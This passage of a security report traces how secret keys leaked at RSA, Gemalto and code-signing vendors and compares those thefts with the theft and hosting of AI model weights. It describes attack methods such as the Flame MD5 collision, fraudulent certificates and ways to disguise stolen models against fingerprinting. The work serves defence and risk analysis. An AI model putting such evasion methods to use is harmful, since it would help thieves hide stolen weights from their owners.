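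RSA's own admission is better evidence, because RSA had strong commercial reasons not to make it. In an open letter in early June, its chairman, Art Coviello, wrote that information taken in March "had been used as an element of an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quoted the letter, in which RSA also offered to replace some customers' tokens. RSA did not say that the stolen information was seeds, although the security company Sophos thought the evidence for that was growing.

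The evidence for other victims is weaker. eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* covered claims about two more defence contractors, but noted that an internal L-3 memo did not explain why L-3 blamed SecurID. Coviello (2011) told a congressional committee that October, in *Written Testimony*, that RSA knew of only one attack in which the stolen information had reportedly played a part, and that the target had called the attack unsuccessful.

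Ten years later, Curry said the theft had probably been harmless. In his account, the stolen SecurID data was encrypted, and in March RSA could not tell whether the intruders also had the key. They attacked again in April and failed. In October RSA found evidence that they had come back for the key, and concluded that they had probably never had it. RSA decided not to publish this, because customers had already dealt with the risk and another round of news might do more harm.

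This is hard to reconcile with RSA's letter about Lockheed. If the intruders could not read the data, it is unclear what they used from it in May. Even if they lacked the key in April, they could have obtained it by then. Curry was also defending his former employer on his new employer's podcast, and nobody outside RSA has been able to check his evidence. RSA's letter deserves more weight because it was written within weeks of the attack and went against the company's interests. The stolen data probably helped the attack on Lockheed, but the claims about L-3 and Northrop Grumman remain unproven.

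### Why a SIM card's key opens old calls

Gemalto was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network. It produced some 2 billion a year for about 450 phone companies, according to The Intercept (2015). Each card contains a secret key called a Ki, and the phone company keeps a copy.

A SIM card's key, the Ki, works much like a SecurID seed, but with a random number instead of the time. When a phone connects, the network sends it this number. The SIM and the network each combine the number with the Ki to compute a response and a temporary key. The response proves that the card is genuine, and the temporary key encrypts the call between the phone and the network.

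The network sends the random number unencrypted, so someone recording the radio signals gets both the number and the encrypted call. They also need the Ki to work out the temporary key. If they obtain it a year later, they can combine it with the number, recreate the key and listen to the recording. A stolen SecurID seed gives no such access to past sessions, because the server rejects old codes.

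Some internet services avoid this weakness with forward secrecy. The two sides agree on a new key for each conversation and then destroy it, so a long-term key stolen later cannot decrypt old recordings. The Intercept reported that mobile networks did not use forward secrecy.

### GCHQ's search for keys in transit

A phone company that buys a batch of SIM cards also needs a file of their keys. In February 2015, The Intercept published documents from the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden that described how the British intelligence agency GCHQ collected such files. The most detailed document, GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010), is an internal report on a trial of automated collection.

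GCHQ already had a large store of intercepted communications. Suppliers and phone companies often sent keys by email or FTP with encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally with no encryption. Analysts searched the store for messages in which "Ki" appeared close to "IMSI" (the number that identifies a subscriber). A match was often a list of subscribers and their keys, so GCHQ could collect keys without breaking into the company that made them.

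The trial automated this search over six two-week periods, from the end of December 2009 to late March 2010. The first period produced 7,802 keys. The last produced about 85,000, nearly all from one Somali phone company that was not on GCHQ's list of targets. In a comparison, the automatic search missed most of the messages that analysts found by hand, often because the file did not contain the word "IMSI".

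The Intercept wrote that GCHQ harvested millions of keys over three months, but the trial produced only a little over 100,000. GCHQ's larger totals also included batches from partner agencies and keys it had generated itself. The report says a few known keys could often be used to generate much larger batches, which should be impossible if a manufacturer chooses every key at random.

Other documents concern Gemalto directly. GCHQ looked through the email and Facebook accounts of Gemalto employees for ways into the company, and planted malware on several of its computers. One slide says of Gemalto, "we believe we have their entire network". In 2011, GCHQ was trying to get into Gemalto's French headquarters and its "core data repositories". These documents describe access and intentions, but do not give the number of keys taken from inside Gemalto.

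### Gemalto's reply

Gemalto published its findings on 25 February 2015, six days after the story appeared. It had detected sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011, and it accepted that GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had probably carried out an operation against it. But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. By 2010 it had widely adopted a secure system for sending keys to customers, with rare exceptions. It also said that it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents, including the Somali one, and that stolen keys would expose only calls on older 2G networks.

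Outside experts doubted that six days was long enough for a company to rule out a five-year-old intrusion by two intelligence agencies. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that Gemalto had learned of the operation from journalists. When The Intercept first contacted the company, its security team had looked for traces and found none. The cryptographer Matthew Green also questioned the claim about newer networks, because no encryption can withstand the theft of its keys. He had told The Intercept that stealing keys mattered more for 3G and 4G, whose encryption is harder to break by other means.

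GCHQ's report supports part of Gemalto's defence. GCHQ had expected SIM suppliers to account for much of the email traffic containing keys, but they accounted for only 38 of about 1,700 associations between email addresses and that traffic. Hardware makers accounted for 743 and phone companies for 603. GCHQ suggested that suppliers might be using stronger encryption, and noted elsewhere that such encryption had become standard for large suppliers. The supplier figure is low even though some supplier staff may have used private email accounts, which the report counted separately.

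The same report weakens the argument about 2G. GCHQ's tool did not yet handle keys specific to 3G, which fits Gemalto's account of the trial, but the report listed support for them as future work. The report dates from April 2010, before GCHQ tried to get further into Gemalto.

The documents are strong evidence that GCHQ collected keys in bulk as companies sent them to one another. They don't establish that it stole Gemalto's entire store of keys, and Gemalto could not prove that it hadn't. Schneier, in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*, thought it extremely unlikely that the agencies had attacked only one firm, and The Intercept's documents include plans for similar operations against Gemalto's German competitor Giesecke & Devrient.

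### Copies of model weights on partners' servers

AI developers also send copies of valuable secrets to other companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI documentation says that Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, separately from OpenAI's own services. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, which offers models from Anthropic and others, says that the developer delivers a model and Amazon copies it into accounts that only Amazon's staff can enter. Since 2025, Google has let customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres, even on networks with no internet connection.

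A partner can sell access to a model without having a copy of it. When Anthropic's models became available through Microsoft's Foundry service in November 2025, they ran on Anthropic's infrastructure while Microsoft provided access and billing, according to Anthropic's documentation. This avoids another copy for a partner to guard, although Anthropic rents much of its computing power from cloud companies.

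RSA had every customer's seeds, but each customer had only its own, so a break-in at Lockheed's login server could expose only Lockheed's tokens. With model weights, every host has the complete secret, so a thief can target whichever host is easiest to steal from. If five hosts each had an independent 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10 percent. The real chances are unknown. A large cloud provider may well protect weights better than a young AI company does, but its copy still adds to the risk if the developer also keeps one.

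The two leaks that RAND counted, of models from Meta and Mistral, show that a thief may not need to break into the developer. Meta was giving copies of its model to approved researchers when somebody posted it online in March 2023. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked the Mistral model.

A developer also has to send each new model to every host. GCHQ's searches worked because many companies sent keys with weak encryption or none. A developer can encrypt the weights strongly and send the decryption key by a separate route. The size of the weights might make a theft conspicuous elsewhere, but it offers less protection on a connection where staff expect very large transfers.

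Once the host has its copy of the weights, the developer may see little of what happens to it. Amazon says that model developers cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts, which protects the customers' privacy. It also means that Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice if somebody copies the weights, much as Lockheed had to rely on RSA to notice the theft of its token data. A contract could require the host to report every access to the weight files without revealing any prompts. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard in a partner's environment. This makes the company consider the partner's security, but the documentation does not record who has accessed the weights.

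RSA kept seeds after delivering them because a customer might need them again. A hosting partner might keep an old model for the same reason, or forget to delete it. The developer can write a deletion date into the contract, but would usually have to trust the partner's assurance that no backup remains.

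## Stolen and forged code-signing keys

RSA and Gemalto held secrets for their customers. Software companies guard their own keys, which they use to sign the programs they publish. Since at least 2003, malware authors have obtained such signatures by copying or misusing keys, forging certificates, or buying certificates under false names.

A developer attaches the signature to the finished program, along with a certificate from a CA. Windows can then check who published the program and whether anyone has altered it since. These checks do not show whether the program is harmless.

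### What malware gains from a signature

When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows shows the publisher's name if the signature is valid and warns of an unknown publisher if it isn't. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017), a study of Windows programs, describes other advantages of signing. Some antivirus products skip signed files to save time and avoid false alarms. Since Windows Vista, drivers, which run with deep access to the machine, have needed a signature backed by a trusted certificate authority (CA). CAs check applicants for Extended Validation (EV) certificates more strictly, and a new program signed with one also got past SmartScreen, Microsoft's filter for unfamiliar downloads, without first having to build up a reputation.

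Even an invalid signature could help malware evade antivirus software. Researchers took signatures from two unrelated programs and pasted each one onto five known ransomware files, making ten altered copies. The signatures did not match the files, so any proper check would have rejected them. Yet 34 antivirus products that recognised the original ransomware missed at least one of the altered copies.

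A signature can also remain valid after its certificate expires. Developers usually have a timestamping authority confirm when they signed a program. If a certificate was valid during 2020 and the timestamp shows June 2020, Windows can still accept the program in 2026. This keeps old software working, but Windows can also keep accepting timestamped malware unless the CA revokes the certificate.

### Keys copied from hardware makers

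Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, was discovered in June 2010. Its drivers carried valid signatures from Realtek, a large Taiwanese maker of computer chips. Chappell's *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader* points out that one driver was apparently built in January 2009 but signed only in January 2010. The attackers may have had to wait a year for a stolen key, although they could have faked the build date.

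VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July 2010. The next day the security company ESET (2010) identified a similar driver signed with a key belonging to JMicron, another Taiwanese company. Both companies had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park, but so did hundreds of others, and no public investigation has established how the keys got out. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates*, published on Securelist, suggests that both companies might have been infected with a Trojan such as Zeus, which stole certificates from infected machines. It also considers the possibility that an insider took the keys.

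Kaspersky's researchers had thought it infeasible to revoke such a large manufacturer's certificate, because doing so would make much legitimate software unusable. VeriSign limited the damage by dating the revocation to the day the attackers signed the malware. According to Kim and colleagues, programs Realtek had signed before that date therefore kept their valid signatures, while those it signed later lost theirs. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* warned that the existing worm's driver would still load without any alert, and that revocation only stopped the attackers from signing more malware.

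Duqu, a spying program that shared code with Stuxnet, appeared in 2011 with a driver signed in the name of C-Media, another company in Taiwan. The researchers who analysed it believed the attackers had stolen C-Media's key too. The CA revoked the certificate that October, ten months before it would have expired.

In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker Nvidia and published some of what it took, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Anyone who downloaded the files could sign malware as Nvidia, and several people soon did. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because it makes an exception for some older certificates to keep old hardware working.

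### Adobe and Bit9: signing from inside the company

In September 2012 Adobe announced that intruders had obtained valid Adobe signatures for two malicious tools, one of which extracted password hashes from Windows. Adobe kept its signing key in an HSM and found no evidence that anyone had copied it. The intruders had taken over a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs. The server was allowed to send files to Adobe's signing service, which signed whatever it received, so the intruders could use the key without possessing it, as at DigiNotar.

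Adobe revoked the certificate for everything signed after 10 July 2012 and had to issue new versions of the legitimate software it had signed since then. It also set up a temporary signing service in which a person checked offline that each file was really Adobe software before signing it. This check resembled a signing ceremony and addressed the weakness the intruders had exploited, but such checks are slow for a company that releases software constantly.

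Bit9, an American security company, disclosed a similar intrusion in February 2013. Its product allowed customers' computers to run only approved programs, and automatically approved anything with Bit9's own signature. By the company's account, intruders got in through a flaw in a web server in July 2012 and reached a virtual machine with access to one of Bit9's signing certificates. They signed 32 malicious files and used some of them against three customers. Bit9 had not installed its own product on the affected machine. The company shut the machine down soon afterwards for unrelated reasons and did not turn it back on until January 2013, which helps explain why Bit9 took so long to notice the intrusion.

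### How Flame got a Microsoft certificate without a theft

Flame, a spying program found mainly in the Middle East in 2012, spread within local networks by posing as an update from Microsoft. Its developers forged a Microsoft certificate without stealing a Microsoft key. They did this by finding a collision, which is a pair of different documents with the same hash.

Microsoft ran an automatic service that gave business customers certificates for licensing its remote desktop software. Recent versions of Windows would not accept these certificates for signing programs, but the service still used MD5, an old hash function with known weaknesses. The attack worked roughly as follows, if MD5 simply added up all the digits in a document:

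1. The attackers drafted two certificates. The digits of the harmless licensing certificate added up to 370, and those of a false certificate that could sign programs added up to 610.
2. They added filler digits worth 240 to the harmless certificate, so that both came to 610.
3. They requested the harmless certificate. Microsoft's server worked out the hash, 610, and signed it.
4. They moved the signature to the false certificate. Windows worked out its hash, also got 610, and accepted the signature.

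MD5 was meant to mix its input so thoroughly that nobody could choose filler in this way, but researchers had learned to do it with a large amount of computation. In 2008 a team used the technique to forge a CA certificate as a demonstration. Flame's developers also had to predict the serial number and dates that Microsoft's server would put in the certificate, because any difference would have changed the hash. Kim and colleagues note that Flame's developers used a version of the attack that nobody had seen before.

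An HSM would not have prevented this forgery, because the request to the server looked ordinary and an HSM would have signed the same hash. Microsoft had to stop trusting the licensing certificates and abandon MD5. It stopped accepting MD5 for certificates in 2013.

### Certificates obtained under false names

A criminal can persuade a CA to issue a certificate for a new key instead of stealing an existing one. The criminal generates the key pair and applies in the name of a real company or a shell company set up for the purpose. The resulting signature is as valid as one made with a stolen key. Better protection of developers' keys would not prevent this, because no developer's key is stolen and the failure is in the CA's identity checks.

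Companies that don't write software are convenient to impersonate because they have no reason to look for certificates in their names. Kim and colleagues found malware signed in the name of a Korean delivery company. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how applicants get around CAs' identity checks. CAs often check public registers to confirm that a company exists, and some countries' registers are less reliable than others. An applicant whose certificate has been revoked may get another by changing the name slightly, for example by replacing the capital I in "SOLUTIONS" with a lowercase L. After Sectigo revoked two certificates belonging to one group of malware authors, the group obtained 16 more from the same CA.

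Criminals can pay others to apply for code-signing certificates on their behalf. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) examined four leading vendors in an underground market for these certificates. By 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest was selling signatures as a service. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), customers paid the group thousands of dollars, uploaded their malware and got it back signed. Fox Tempest signed the malware through Artifact Signing, Microsoft's own service for software developers. The Hacker News (2026) linked the group to several ransomware operations, including Qilin and Akira, and reported that its fraudulent certificates lasted only 72 hours.

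Microsoft seized the group's website in May 2026, took hundreds of its virtual machines offline and revoked more than 1,000 certificates, according to Malpedia, a reference site on malware. Abuse of signing certificates continued. In November 2026, Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026) described malware with another three-day Microsoft certificate, issued to "Marquee Audio Visual Limited". Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) described a malicious file with an EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice. Neither case has a known connection to Fox Tempest. According to Rogue Authority, an AI model wrote both analyses.

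Attackers can also intercept a certificate on its way to a genuine customer. In April 2026 someone used the customer chat of DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, to send its support staff a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. It contained malware, which infected two computers. SecurityWeek reported that DigiCert found one infection the next day but missed the other until 14 April, because the security software on that computer was not working properly.

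Support staff could see what customers saw in their accounts, including the initialization codes for EV certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. According to The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026), such a code and an approved order were enough to collect the certificate. The attackers could therefore sign as a company whose identity DigiCert had checked correctly, without accessing that company's network.

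Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* reports that DigiCert revoked 33 of the 60 certificates as a precaution, because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. The headline of Antipov's (2026) Russian article, *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, puts the number of stolen signatures at 75. DigiCert backdated each revocation to the certificate's issue date so that none of the signatures would remain valid.

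### Counting the abuse in 2017 and 2026

Well-known cases such as Stuxnet give little idea of how common each method is. Kim and colleagues tried to measure this with data from the antivirus company Symantec. They started with about 70 million files that had triggered the company's software, removed unwanted but not clearly malicious programs such as adware, and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products flagged as malicious. This left 189 pieces of correctly signed malware, which used 111 certificates.

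To work out how the malware authors had obtained each certificate, the team looked at what else had been signed with it. If they found harmless programs as well as malware, they inferred that a genuine developer had lost control of the key. If they found only malware, they looked for the company in business directories. If the company existed, its identity had probably been stolen; otherwise, it was probably a shell company.

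Zhao and colleagues had a far larger dataset, with 3.2 million signed malicious files from 2006 to 2024. They relied on the reasons CAs give for revoking certificates. The table leaves out adware and similar programs.

| Certificates from trusted CAs that signed malware | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Key copied or signing machine misused | 75 | 238 |
| Another company's identity | 22 | 184 |
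| Invented or shell company | 5 | 114 |
| Cause unknown | 9 | 11,261 |
| Total | 111 | 11,797 |
| Revoked | 27 (24%) | 2,072 (18%) |

Lost keys accounted for about three-quarters of the classified certificates in the first study and under half in the second, but the two figures are not comparable. The second study could classify fewer than 5 percent of its certificates, because most CAs had not revoked the certificate or had not given a useful reason. Thefts that nobody noticed would usually have been recorded as "cause unknown". The first study would have overcounted thefts, because malware authors who also signed harmless programs would have looked like victims. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence of a shift towards fraud, as they found a noticeable rise within their own data in certificates obtained under stolen and invented identities.

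Owners often don't know they have lost control of a key. Kim and colleagues heard back from eight affected companies, five of which had been unaware of the abuse. In the later study, 78 percent of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft. Malware signed with stolen keys also took longer to detect. It first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days for malware signed with certificates obtained under another company's identity.

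Revocation is less useful when few certificate authorities (CAs) carry it out. When Zhao and colleagues tested malicious files signed with certificates from trusted CAs, about 91,000 still passed Windows's checks. CAs could no longer revoke nearly 4,000 of the certificates, mostly because their own intermediate certificates had expired.

### Why these keys leak more often than root keys

ICANN needs the root key of the domain name system about four times a year, so it can bring people together each time. A software company may sign many test versions and releases in a day, so it usually automates signing. A connected machine must therefore be able to use the key at any hour without human approval.

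That machine is often an ordinary build server or a programmer's computer. It runs code from many people and downloads components from elsewhere, so an intruder has many ways in. One company told Kim and colleagues that its key might have been stolen because every developer could access the machines that stored it. Code-signing keys also have far more owners than root keys, which belong to a few hundred CAs with specialist staff to protect them. Any small software company may have a code-signing key.

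Malware on a build machine can get itself signed without stealing the key. Induc, first found in 2009, infected computers that had the Delphi programming tool and inserted itself into every program they produced. The developers then signed and distributed the infected programs themselves. Kim and colleagues found Induc on 93,016 machines in Symantec's data, only 180 of which were used to write Delphi programs.

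Like code-signing keys, the weights of an AI model that serves customers are in use all day. A build server needs only signatures, so its owner can move the key to a hardware security module (HSM) elsewhere, but the machines that run a model must compute with the weights themselves.

### Mandatory hardware for code-signing keys

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-13* (2022) requires all code-signing keys to be kept in hardware certified to at least level 2 of FIPS 140-2, or to a comparable level of Common Criteria, an international scheme. A developer can use a USB token, an HSM or a cloud service that keeps the key in such hardware. The Forum's *Ballot CSC-17* (2022) moved the starting date to 1 June 2023 to give everyone about a year to prepare.

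Until June 2023, developers could generate the key for an ordinary code-signing certificate in software, which made it easy to copy and share (Entrust, 2022). CAs mostly relied on customers' promises to protect their keys. CAs now have to verify that the key is in suitable hardware; EV certificates already had stricter rules. An earlier hardware requirement, announced by a group of leading CAs in December 2016, achieved little. Microsoft told CAs to comply from February 2017, but when Kim and colleagues checked the policies of the ten largest code-signing CAs, only one followed the new guidelines.

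The 2023 rule should make thefts like those from Realtek and Nvidia much harder, because an intruder can no longer simply copy the key file. It would not have stopped the misuse at Adobe, where the key was already in an HSM. It also does not stop a criminal who obtains a certificate under a false name, because the criminal can buy a compliant token or use a cloud service.

No published study has measured whether thefts fell after June 2023. Zhao and colleagues call the rule a notable improvement, but they did not compare thefts before and after it. Their data ends in autumn 2024, when some three-year certificates issued under the old rules were still valid. The 2026 cases are consistent with attackers moving from copying keys to obtaining certificates by fraud, but there are few of these cases, and identity fraud was already growing before the rule took effect. Stricter rules for keys may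 not prevent this fraud, since attackers still obtained EV certificates from DigiCert and in the chiropractors' name after EV keys had been under stricter rules for years.

The Forum has since shortened the maximum life of code-signing certificates to 460 days for those issued from 1 March 2026, according to Encryption Consulting's *Understanding the CA/Browser Forum Code Signing Requirements*. This limits how long a thief can sign new malware with a developer's key, but it will matter less to people who obtain certificates by fraud. Zhao and colleagues found that 84 percent of the certificates obtained under stolen or invented identities were valid for only about a year anyway, and Fox Tempest's customers paid for signatures from certificates that lasted three days.

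## Why misuse of a stolen key can be seen and use of stolen weights mostly cannot

Researchers can count signed malware because attackers have to put it on other people's computers, where antivirus software may find it. A forged signature is useful only if a verifier accepts it, so each use gives someone else something the thief made, which they can examine and copy. The false Google certificate had to reach a Gmail user's browser, and Storm-0558's tokens had to reach Microsoft's mail servers. Both operations were discovered at those points.

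A thief can use a stolen decryption key without sending anything to a verifier. A spy who has recorded an encrypted phone call and has the SIM card's key can decrypt the recording on a private computer. The phone company receives no unusual request, so its records don't show whether the spy has decrypted any calls or how many.

Stolen weights are more like the decryption key. The thief runs them on their own machines and gets answers without ever contacting the developer. The thief may later share an answer as a report or a piece of software, but the recipient can use it without knowing which model wrote it.

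Using a model through its developer's service leaves records. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic could count the accounts and exchanges because every request passed through its servers. With a copy of the weights, the companies could have generated those answers without sending Anthropic any requests.

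### Public logs of certificates

The DigiNotar breach prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record website certificates. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes how it works:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA prepares a "precertificate" with the same details.
2. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed receipt.
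4. The CA puts the receipts in the finished certificate and gives it to the website's operator.
5. A visitor's browser refuses to load the site unless the certificate has receipts from enough logs that the browser recognises.

A thief with a CA's key could still sign a false certificate in private, but a browser that requires receipts would reject it. To get the receipts, the thief would have to submit the certificate to the logs, where the owner of the imitated website could find it. Even a thief who planned to deceive only one person would have to do this, because that person's browser makes the same check.

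The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. Each log combines the hashes of all its certificates into a single number. Suppose four certificates have the hashes 3, 8, 5 and 9, and the log combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 7, adding the second and keeping the last two digits. The first pair gives 29 and the second gives 44. Combining 29 and 44 gives 47, which the log signs and publishes.

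If the operator later replaced the second certificate with one whose hash was 2, the result would be 5 instead of 47, and anyone who had saved the 47 could prove the log had changed. When four new certificates arrive, with a combined value of 60, the log combines 47 and 60 to get 89 and publishes both 60 and 89, so anyone can check that 89 was computed from 47. Real logs use a strong hash function, so an operator can't find a replacement certificate that gives the same result. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so outsiders need to compare the numbers they receive.

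Certificate Transparency does not reveal the theft of a website's own private key, because the genuine certificate is already in the logs and the thief can show it to visitors without asking a CA for a new one.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A public log helps only if somebody reads it. The internet company Cloudflare runs a DNS resolver at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025.

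Cloudflare was unusually well placed to find the unauthorized certificates, because it runs its own certificate logs and a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists three failures: its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, it had too many certificates to review by hand and had not built good enough filters, and it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because the alerts were so noisy. Somebody posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days, and began to investigate only after a third report on a public mailing list.

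Outsiders kept looking, and in the mailing-list discussion *Incident Report* (2025), one participant reported that someone had found another suspicious Fina certificate, for an Oracle address.

Fina said that it had issued the certificates for 1.1.1.1 by mistake during internal testing and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no sign of abuse but could not verify Fina's account. An attacker positioned between a user and Cloudflare could have answered the user directly, probably without Cloudflare seeing anything. The blog Unmitigated Risk made the general point that once a CA has issued a certificate, nobody can tell what its holder used it for. The logs show that a certificate exists, but someone still has to investigate whether it harmed anyone.

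Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Most DNS software, unlike browsers, does not require receipts from the logs, so an attacker targeting that software could have used a certificate that appeared in no log.

Cloudflare has since tried to send its customers fewer harmless alerts. An owner who receives dozens of them may well ignore the one that matters. Yang and Nakarikanti reported in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the service covered more than 650,000 customer domains. Many of its emails had been about certificates that Cloudflare itself had obtained for those customers, such as routine renewals.

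### Records of genuine tokens and hidden marks

Login tokens do not go into public logs, but the company that issues them can keep its own record. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google redesigned its login system after the 2009 break-in to rely as much as possible on stateful tokens. Google gives each of these tokens a unique number and stores it in a database. When somebody presents a token, the server checks both the signature and the database.

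Suppose Google has issued tokens 5001 and 5002 and recorded them in a database. A thief with the signing key makes token 5003 in a minister's name. The signature is valid, but the database has no token 5003, so the server rejects it. To get in, the thief would also need to copy the number of a genuine token or add an entry to the database. Microsoft's mail servers did not make this check in 2023.

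The drawback is that every server has to consult the database. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems*, many cloud services use self-contained tokens because they work efficiently across many separate systems. The Board also noted that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins cannot check the database. Those services would still accept a good forgery.

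Some cloud providers put hidden marks in their tokens instead. A provider might secretly make the last two digits of every token's number depend on the time of issue. A thief who had the signing key but didn't know the rule would guess the digits wrong 99 times in 100, and the provider would know from a wrong guess that somebody else had its key. A thief might work out the rule by studying genuine tokens, so the Board recommended such marks as a "canary in the coal mine", not as a barrier. The Board thought Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the 2023 intrusion by itself if it had checked whether tokens matched the way it made them.

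Microsoft did use a similar clue once it knew which key the intruders had. Its own login system no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, so any token with that signature had to be forged. Microsoft searched its logs for such tokens to find the victims. The intruders tried to make more tokens after Microsoft invalidated the key, which gave investigators more evidence.

Such checks catch even a single forgery if the server runs them automatically. Other methods work better the more often the thief uses the key, so a thief who picks few targets, as Storm-0558 did, is harder to notice. A thief who signs malware and sends it to three people may go undetected for years, because no antivirus company receives a copy.

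### Two leaked models that people recognised

The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted became known because somebody published the weights. About a week after Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The post named the model, and Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher with access to Meta's official files, told The Verge that the leaked version matched them.

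The Mistral model was harder to identify. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, without naming its developer. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral and gave similar answers. Within days, Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was one of the company's older models. He said the leaked copy was watermarked and quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save memory).

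In both cases, the leaker gave the public the evidence needed to recognise the weights. Anyone could download Miqu, prompt it and compare its outputs with those of Mistral's service. A thief who wanted the model for private use would have no reason to upload it.

### Recognising a model by its fingerprint

A thief who intended to release or sell a stolen model could disguise it first. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists common methods, including further training, quantisation, reordering the weights and pruning, which removes parts of the model. These can hide a model's origin while keeping most of its abilities. Model fingerprinting is meant to identify a disguised model by features it acquired during its original training.

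The most reliable methods require the weights themselves. Comparing two files directly would fail if the thief had reordered the numbers, so testers look for properties that reordering doesn't change. Suppose one step in a tiny model multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2. The thief could swap the two results and adjust the next step to match. The file would look different, but the step would still stretch one input by 3 and the other by 2. These stretching factors are called singular values, and *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint based on them and related numbers called eigenvalues.

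SELF tested its fingerprinting method on Llama2-7B, a small Meta model, by training the model further to change its fingerprint. The fingerprint stayed close to the original even after so much training that the model worked significantly worse. Attempts to make it resemble the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, an unrelated model, had little success. In these tests, a thief would have damaged the model before hiding its origin.

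That is encouraging for owners, but a state or a large company could retrain stolen weights much more than researchers usually test. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* warns that extensive further training, or pruning that removes whole structures, can change the weights enough to limit how well this kind of fingerprint works.

If the thief sells access to the model but keeps the weights private, a tester can only send prompts and study the replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which such tests were less reliable than tests that used the weights, because the same model can answer a question differently each time.

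*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tries to get around this with prompts designed to make a model consistently prefer one word to another. Suppose the owner has 100 such prompts, and its model prefers the first word every time. An unrelated model might do so for about 50 of them, so a suspect that does so for 90 is very likely to be a relative. The researchers set the threshold for a match by testing models they knew to be unrelated. In tests on five original models and around 700 suspects, they reported that the method outperformed three earlier ones.

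A disguised service can still be hard to test. *Stemma* (2026) notes that many earlier fingerprints depend on particular replies, which may change when the host adds its own instructions or trains the model further. It reports that its own method gave more consistent results across these changes. But *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) argues that researchers have done little systematic study of how such tests hold up against malicious attacks. For example, a host who suspected a test could refuse any prompt that looked odd.

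All of these methods need either the weights or a way to send prompts to the model. If a state used a stolen model only inside its own offices, testers would have neither, so they could not identify the model even with a perfect fingerprint.

### Whether a state would give itself away

A state might still expose itself through the products it released, the people it employed or the messages its officials sent. Heavier use of a stolen model would make this more likely, since serving it to millions of people would take large data centres and many engineers, any of whom might reveal the theft. The owner's government might also learn of the theft from spies or intercepted messages.

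A product built on stolen weights would be ambiguous evidence of the theft, though. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models through distillation, MeriTalk reported. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China has rejected the allegations. If a Chinese model suddenly resembled Claude, either distillation or honest progress could plausibly explain it. Finding no record of distillation would not point to stolen weights either, because companies have also bought logs of other people's conversations with the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI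 companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

A more serious risk for the thief is that someone who knows about the theft will reveal it. Snowden's documents exposed GCHQ's collection of SIM card keys, but only about five years after the trial run they described. An intelligence service that learned of a theft might also keep quiet to protect its source.

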